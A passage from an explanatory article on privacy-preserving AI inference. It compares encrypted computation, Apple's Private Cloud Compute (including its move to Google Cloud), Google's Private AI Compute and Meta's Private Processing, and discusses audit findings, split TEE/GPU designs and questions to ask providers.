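LeNet is tiny, so most of the delay over long distances is spent waiting for messages to travel. A round trip between Seoul and Stockholm takes about 250 milliseconds, so about 290 round trips fit in 72.7 seconds. The cryptography is slow even without a network. On one laptop, a small image classifier took 0.5 milliseconds unprotected, 466 milliseconds with two participants and 3,272 milliseconds with five.

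Combining models doesn't always improve the answer. When five owners trained their models on moderately different mixtures of images, averaging the predictions gave 60.3% accuracy, compared with 50.3% for the best single model. When the mixtures were extremely different, averaging gave 28.6%, compared with 40.5% for the best single model. Hospitals with very different patients would need to test whether combining their models improves accuracy enough to justify the wait.

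### What encryption leaves exposed

Encryption doesn't hide who is asking, when, or roughly how much text they send. Fan and colleagues treat the length of the query and the running time as public. In Kanpak and Unat's system, the server's sequence of operations depends on the lengths of the prompt and answer but not on the words, so running time should reveal little beyond those lengths. But the user has to choose the answer's length in advance, and padding every query to the same length would make short ones take as much computation as long ones.

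Shortcuts that save computation can also leak information about the query. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. If the server runs only the chosen subnetworks, the choice reveals something about the token. *SecMoE* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) hides the choice with a two-party protocol. When the model's size increased 63-fold, the running time rose 15.2-fold.

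A user's actions after receiving an answer can reveal what they asked. Someone who receives an encrypted diagnosis and then searches for a clinic on the same company's website reveals a good deal about their health to the company. With CKKS, sharing the decrypted results is also risky because they contain small errors related to the secret key. An attacker who obtains enough of those results may be able to work out the key, so an app should never send the raw decrypted numbers back to the server, even in an error report.

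A dishonest server could learn about an encrypted query from how the user reacts to the answer. For example, it could compute a garbled answer if the query mentions pregnancy and a normal one otherwise. The server couldn't tell which answer it had produced, but a repeated request from the user would suggest that the answer was garbled. This wouldn't break the encryption, which hides the query but doesn't control what the server computes. The server could also run a cheaper model than the one the user paid for.

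The three encrypted systems in the table assume that the server follows the protocol. Mosformer, a three-party system from 2025, is designed to withstand a participant that cheats. Cryptographic proofs can show that a server ran the right computation. Both approaches add overhead. Attested hardware can identify the program a server is running, and the program runs at close to normal speed, but the user has to trust the hardware.

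## Sending the query to a cloud whose software can be checked

A cloud service can use attested hardware to answer queries, much as Google uses it to train Gboard's models. The device checks the software in the server's trusted execution environment (TEE), then encrypts the query so that only that software can read it. Inference needs no added noise, because the answer goes only to the person who asked. But each query comes from one person, so the system must also stop the operator from routing that person's queries to a server the operator has tampered with.

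Apple introduced the best-documented system of this kind, Private Cloud Compute (PCC), in 2024. Its servers, called nodes, handle requests too demanding for the model on an iPhone, iPad or Mac. The nodes decrypt each query to process it, because homomorphic encryption doesn't yet work with models of this size. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), an assessment by a security company, says the main difficulty is that the nodes need readable data, but calls Apple's design exceptional.

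### One request, from the phone to deletion

Suppose Dana asks her iPhone to write an appeal to the insurer that refused to pay for her scan, but the phone's own model isn't capable enough. *Private Cloud Compute* describes how Apple's cloud then handles the request.

1. The phone prepares a request containing Dana's text, the model it needs and some settings.
2. It contacts Apple through a relay run by another company, which hides its IP address. It supplies a single-use credential and enough information to route the request, but nothing that identifies Dana.
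3. Apple's load balancer, which spreads work across the servers, returns a list of nodes that are probably free.
4. The phone checks that each node has a valid certificate and attests to software listed in a public transparency log.
5. The phone encrypts the request so that only the nodes that passed can read it.
6. One node decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the letter and deletes Dana's data.

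The request can keep Dana's name and account number, so the letter won't lack details that a rewritten query might have left out.

The credential has to prove that the request is legitimate without revealing who sent it. Apple uses RSA blind signatures, which can be illustrated with small numbers and arithmetic modulo 33, where only the remainder after dividing by 33 is kept. The issuer signs a number by raising it to a secret power, 7, and anyone can check a signature by cubing it. The phone wants a signature on 5. It picks a random number, 2, and computes 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves 7, so it sends the issuer 7. The issuer signs this and returns 7⁷, which leaves 28. The phone divides by 2 to get 14, which is a valid signature on 5 because 14³ = 2,744, which leaves 5. The issuer has seen only 7 and 28, so it can't recognise 5 and 14 when the phone uses them later.

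### What enforces the five requirements

Apple set five requirements for PCC.

| Requirement | What it means | How Apple enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless computation | A node uses the data only to answer the request and keeps nothing afterwards | The software deletes the data, and each reboot discards the keys to the node's storage |
| Enforceable guarantees | Technical limits protect the data, not staff policies | Nodes run only code that Apple has signed, and load balancers never have the decryption keys |
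| No privileged access at run time | Staff can't get around the protections, even during an outage | Nodes have no remote shell, debugger or general-purpose log |
| Non-targetability | An attacker can't go after one person without attacking the system widely | The relay and credential hide the user, and each request is readable by only a few nodes |
| Verifiable transparency | Researchers can confirm that the software they inspected is the software in use | Apple logs and publishes the software, and phones refuse anything that isn't in the log |

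Statelessness depends partly on the software working properly, since the keys to a node's storage change only when it reboots. Deleting data from memory is also easy to get wrong, as the leftover prompts in llama.cpp showed. Apple's nodes periodically recycle the memory used to handle requests, to limit the harm if data is left behind.

Non-targetability limits the damage from a compromised node but doesn't remove it. Suppose there are 1,000 nodes and each phone encrypts its request to 10 of them, chosen evenly. An attacker who controls one node could decrypt at most 1% of requests. Over 20 requests, Dana would have up to an 18% chance that at least one was exposed. The attacker couldn't choose her in advance, but would know the request was hers if her name was in the letter. To make such attacks harder, Apple photographs each server's components before sealing it and has an outside observer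 monitor further checks at the data centre. Researchers can also test statistically whether the load balancer favours particular nodes.

Apple promises to publish each software image within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if the related software updates come out first. A phone could therefore send queries to software that nobody outside Apple has yet been able to inspect. Apple publishes all the programs but only some of the source code, and it provides tools that let researchers run a version of a node on a Mac.

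### Moving to Google's data centres

In June 2026, Apple announced that Google Cloud would run some PCC requests, including complex reasoning and tasks in which the model uses other software. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that the five requirements stay the same but the hardware differs. The new nodes use Intel processors with TDX (Intel's TEE technology), Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's Titan security chip. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) adds that Apple and Google built open-source software for the host machines so that outsiders can inspect it. Apple's own servers continue to run alongside Google's.

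| Party | Role on Apple's servers | Role on Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | Makes the hardware, approves the software and supplies the phone's checks | Approves the PCC software and supplies the phone's checks |
| Google | None | Runs the data centres and supplies the Titan chip |
| Intel and Nvidia | None | Supply the processors that isolate and attest to the software |
| Relay operator | Hides the user's IP address | Presumably the same |

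Apple controls which software its devices will trust, so Google can't substitute a different program. Apple also maintains an append-only record of every Google machine in the system. For components that could leak user data, attestation must use at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. If someone stole an Intel attestation key, as researchers did with the TEE.fail attack, forged Intel evidence alone would not pass attestation.

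A second root of trust doesn't help against someone who reads the memory of a genuine server. Both sets of evidence would be valid, because the server would be running the right software. The hardware record shows which machines belong to the system, but not whether someone has attached a device to one of them. Google's physical security therefore matters now, which it didn't when Apple ran all the nodes.

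InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* reports a related concern from Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect, who asks what happens if Google receives a government demand that Apple would have fought in court. If the protections hold, Google has only encrypted requests to hand over. A demand to change the PCC software would have to go through Apple and would leave an entry in the log. A secret demand to tamper with the hardware might leave no public trace. Apple said in June that it would phase in the full set of protections over the summer, so a reviewer should check which ones are now active.

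### How Google's and Meta's systems compare

Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025 to run its Gemini models on personal data. In *Private AI Compute*, Google promises that nobody but the user can access the data, "not even Google". Meta's Private Processing does similar work for WhatsApp, such as summarising unread messages, which are normally end-to-end encrypted. *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last revised October 2026) describes the system in detail.

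| | Apple's PCC | Google's Private AI Compute | Meta's Private Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Apple's servers, or Intel, Nvidia and Google chips | AMD processors and TPUs, Google's own AI chips | AMD processors and Nvidia GPUs |
| What outsiders can inspect | All programs and some source code | A public record of the server software, a technical brief and audit results | All programs, for eligible researchers, but not models or system prompts |
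| Who sees the IP address | The relay operator | Outside relay operators | The relay operator at first, then sometimes Meta |
| What the servers store | Nothing after the answer | Nothing so far, but Google plans a memory | Nothing after the session |

An outside relay doesn't always hide the user. NCC Group, a security firm, found that the timing of messages through Google's relay could unmask users under certain conditions, The Hacker News reported. Google considered the risk low because the traffic of many users mixes together. At Meta, the phone always goes through a relay run by the network company Fastly when the system assigns it a server. Some features then send their encrypted messages directly through Meta's network, so Meta may see the phone's IP address. Meta can't use the address to choose the server, but it could learn that a particular person is using the feature.

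Fastly also distributes the public keys for Meta's anonymous credentials. If Meta distributed them itself, it could give one user a unique key and later recognise that user by it. Frequent key changes could have a similar effect, a problem that Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) rates as medium severity.

The three systems' logs differ in strength. Removing an entry from Apple's log would be detectable. Meta uses a log run by Cloudflare, a network company, but acknowledges that it isn't based on a Merkle tree, the structure of linked hashes that usually makes such changes detectable. Users therefore have to trust Cloudflare to keep the record intact. Meta also logs hashes of its models and system prompts without releasing their contents, so outsiders can tell that a prompt has changed but can't read the new version.

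The hidden prompts matter because Private Processing can search the web. To get current information, the model can write a search query and send it out of the TEE as plain text, first to Meta's ordinary servers and then to a search company. A prompt can trigger up to five queries of up to 100 characters each, so as many as 500 readable characters could leave the TEE. A search for whether Northway covers an emergency MRI in pregnancy would reveal most of Dana's problem. Meta doesn't attach the user's identity to the searches, shows the user each query and lets people turn searching off. But outsiders can't read the prompt that is supposed to keep private details out of the queries.

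### Flaws that valid attestation didn't reveal

Two security firms reviewed Meta's system before it launched. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues, eight of them serious. Several would have let an attacker read messages while the phone's checks still passed.

One serious flaw involved configuration files that the server loaded after it had computed the hashes for attestation. A malicious insider could have edited one of these files to make the server load extra code, such as a program that copied every message, without changing the hashes. The same problem affected the tables that describe the hardware to the operating system. The host could have added a fake device to these tables, and the virtual machine would have given it access to protected memory.

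The attestation evidence also contained nothing specific to the connection, so an attacker who broke into one TEE once could have copied its evidence and keys and used them on a fake server anywhere, indefinitely. Meta now includes a random number from the phone in each piece of evidence, so old evidence fails the check. The phone had accepted whatever security patch level the server's firmware reported, but it now takes the level from a certificate signed by AMD, which compromised firmware can't forge.

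Meta fully fixed 16 of the issues before launch and partly fixed four. It left the other eight unfixed, all of them low-severity or informational, and published its reasons. Trail of Bits concluded that the flaws were in the implementation and not in the idea of using TEEs, but it expects other companies to make the same mistakes. A good design or a passed attestation check is therefore only moderate evidence that a system is private.

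### Google's plan for a memory in the cloud

On 23 September 2026, Google announced that it would add memory to Private AI Compute, which until then had erased everything at the end of each task. The memory would let an assistant continue a conversation on another device. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) presents this as on-device privacy for memory in the cloud.

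*Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how this memory would work. Each user would have an encrypted database on Google's servers, and only the user's devices would hold the keys. When the assistant needs the database, a device would open an encrypted channel to a TEE, which would temporarily decrypt the information, answer the request, save anything new and encrypt it all again. Google describes possible uses, such as looking up assembly instructions on a laptop after viewing them through smart glasses, but these are not current features.

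This could protect the database well while nobody is using it. Someone who stole the storage would get only encrypted data, and destroying every copy of the keys would make that data permanently unreadable. The danger is greater during use, because the TEE must be able to decrypt the data, even if the keys normally stay on the user's devices. Breaking into a TEE in a stateless system exposes the requests it is handling, but if the system has memory, a break-in could also expose months of earlier conversations. If Dana asked for help with a shopping list, the TEE might also decrypt records of her pregnancy, medical symptoms and overdue rent. Loading only the relevant entries would reduce this risk.

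Memory also makes it harder to keep requests unlinkable. The server has to find the right database each time, so it needs a label that stays the same across sessions. Unless the design hides which database the TEE opens, Google could tell that the same person had returned, even without knowing who it was. Google might also be able to single out a valuable database for attack, which non-targetability is supposed to prevent.

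In Meta's system, the phone sends the earlier messages again with each request, so the assistant can continue a conversation without storing it on a server. This uses more data, and another device would need its own copy of the history, but a single phone gets much of the benefit of memory while keeping the long-term record local. Google's design would no longer be stateless, but it may still be a reasonable choice for someone who wants one assistant on several devices.

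### Protecting only the sensitive steps

Apple, Google and Meta run the whole model on protected hardware. Two research designs instead keep part of the computation in a TEE and run the heavy multiplication on an ordinary GPU. This could help where protected GPUs are scarce, or where users prefer not to rely on them.

*Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes Talaria, in which the TEE handles the steps that don't need the model's weights, such as normalisation and choosing the next token. For the other steps, the TEE adds a mask to the activations, sends them to the GPU, and removes the mask's effect from the result.

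For example, suppose an activation is (4, 1) and the GPU's secret weights are (3, 5), so the correct output is 4 × 3 + 1 × 5 = 17. During set-up, the TEE sends the GPU a public base, (1, 2), and gets back 1 × 3 + 2 × 5 = 13. To hide the activation, the TEE multiplies the base by a secret number, 10, adds the result to the activation, and sends the GPU the sum, (14, 21). The GPU returns 14 × 3 + 21 × 5 = 147. The TEE subtracts 10 × 13 and gets 17, without receiving the weights.

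In tests, the best attack recovered over 97.5% of prompt tokens from unprotected activations and 1.34% from masked ones. The model's answers were identical with and without masking. Talaria was faster than the other TEE-based designs in the comparison. All of these designs, including Talaria, start answering more slowly than an unprotected service, which can process many users' prompts together.

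The mask has a weakness that these tests don't address. Every mask in the example is a multiple of (1, 2), so doubling the first number and subtracting the second always cancels it. The GPU can calculate 2 × 14 − 21 = 7, which equals 2 × 4 − 1, and so learns the exact value of this combination for the original activation, whatever the secret number was. In general, if an activation has d numbers and the base has m rows, at least d − m combinations are unmasked. The security proof assumes masks that can point in any direction, but Talaria keeps m below d to stop the user from calculating the weights. An attacker might test every word in the vocabulary against the exposed combinations, much as DAGER does with gradients. The attacks in the tests were designed for ordinary activations, so the 1.34% may greatly understate the risk.

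*SpliTEE* (Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026) adds differentially private noise to the activations before sending them from an Intel TEE to the GPU. The TEE subtracts the noise's effect afterwards, as in Talaria, so the noise can be much stronger than in ordinary split inference, where it stays in the calculation and makes the answer less accurate.

Rounding limits how strong the noise can be. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, numbers near a million are spaced 0.0625 apart. If the TEE adds a million to 0.3 and later subtracts it, the result is 0.3125. Such errors build up over many layers, so the designers chose a noise level low enough not to affect the answers.

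SpliTEE ran models with three and four billion weights nearly twice as fast as the Intel TEE alone. It was up to 43% faster than Slalom, a 2019 design that hides activations with random masks. Without noise, an attacker reconstructed almost 80% of the prompt, but with noise, an attacker who had trained on noisy examples did little better than guessing words that unrelated prompts have in common. Both designs assume that the operator follows the protocol, and neither protects against side channels.

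### Trusting chip makers

Local inference avoids the need to trust a distant machine. An attested cloud seems to bring that need back, except that users must trust the chip makers instead of the operator. Meta's threat model, for instance, excludes attacks that involve collusion with the hardware vendors. Even companies that design processors may depend on other chip makers for this protection. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reports that Google's first TPU product with this protection uses AMD processors.

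Local inference also requires some trust in hardware and software, since an iPhone user relies on Apple for both. Sending a query to a server that Apple built therefore adds fewer new parties to trust than it may seem. But it puts many people's queries in one place, where an attacker can reach them together, and it gives the operator physical access to the machine. Meta acknowledges that the memory in its Nvidia GPUs is unencrypted, and so are the links between GPUs when a model needs several. It relies partly on the packaging and speed of the memory and links to make interception difficult.

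Supporters of attested clouds can reply that public logs and outside inspection make cheating detectable, which is a strong argument where software is concerned. An ordinary provider can start recording queries without outsiders noticing, but Apple would have to log the altered program and later publish it, seriously risking its reputation. As with Gboard's log, though, someone has to promptly read what the company publishes.

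Logs are much less useful against attacks on hardware, because someone with a stolen attestation key can claim to be running a logged program. Apple and Meta reduce this risk by recording which machines belong to their systems, so a key from an unlisted chip should fail, though one stolen from a listed chip could still work. For most queries that a local model can't answer, an attested cloud is clearly better than a service that relies on promises alone. If a leaked query would endanger someone, a weaker answer from a local model may be better.

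### Checking a provider's claim

The flaws in Meta's system and the differences between the three services suggest what to ask a provider.

| Question | Reassuring answer | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| When does a query leave the device? | The app shows when this happens and lets the user refuse | The provider says only that most processing is local |
| Who checks the server? | The device, which sends nothing if the check fails | Only the provider |
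| What does the check cover? | Everything the server loads, including configuration files | Some files load after the server computes its hashes |
| Can an attacker reuse old evidence? | No, because it includes a new random number from the device | The same evidence works for many connections |
| Which chips does the device accept? | Listed machines with a patch level certified by the manufacturer | Any genuine chip, or a patch level the server reports about itself |
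| What can outsiders inspect? | Every program, with source code that rebuilds it exactly | Only hashes, or programs released after a long delay |
| Who can link a query to a person? | No single company | The provider sees the IP address or can give users different keys |
| What can leave the server besides the answer? | A short public list of measurements | Web searches, requests to other services or free-form logs |
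| What remains afterwards? | Nothing, or data that only the user's devices can unlock | Data that the provider promises not to read |
| Who has looked for flaws? | Named auditors, with published reports and a list of unresolved issues | An audit that nobody outside can read |

Rebuilding software exactly from its source code is difficult even for a careful company. Trail of Bits found that Meta had made progress but had not fully achieved it. Apple releases only part of its source code, so researchers have to work out what the rest does from its compiled form, which takes longer and makes a hidden flaw easier to miss.

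A reviewer with access to a test version of the system can also do things that should make the check fail, such as altering a configuration file, replaying yesterday's evidence or reporting a false patch level. The reviewer then sees whether the device still sends its query. Trail of Bits says such tests could have caught many of the problems it found at Meta.
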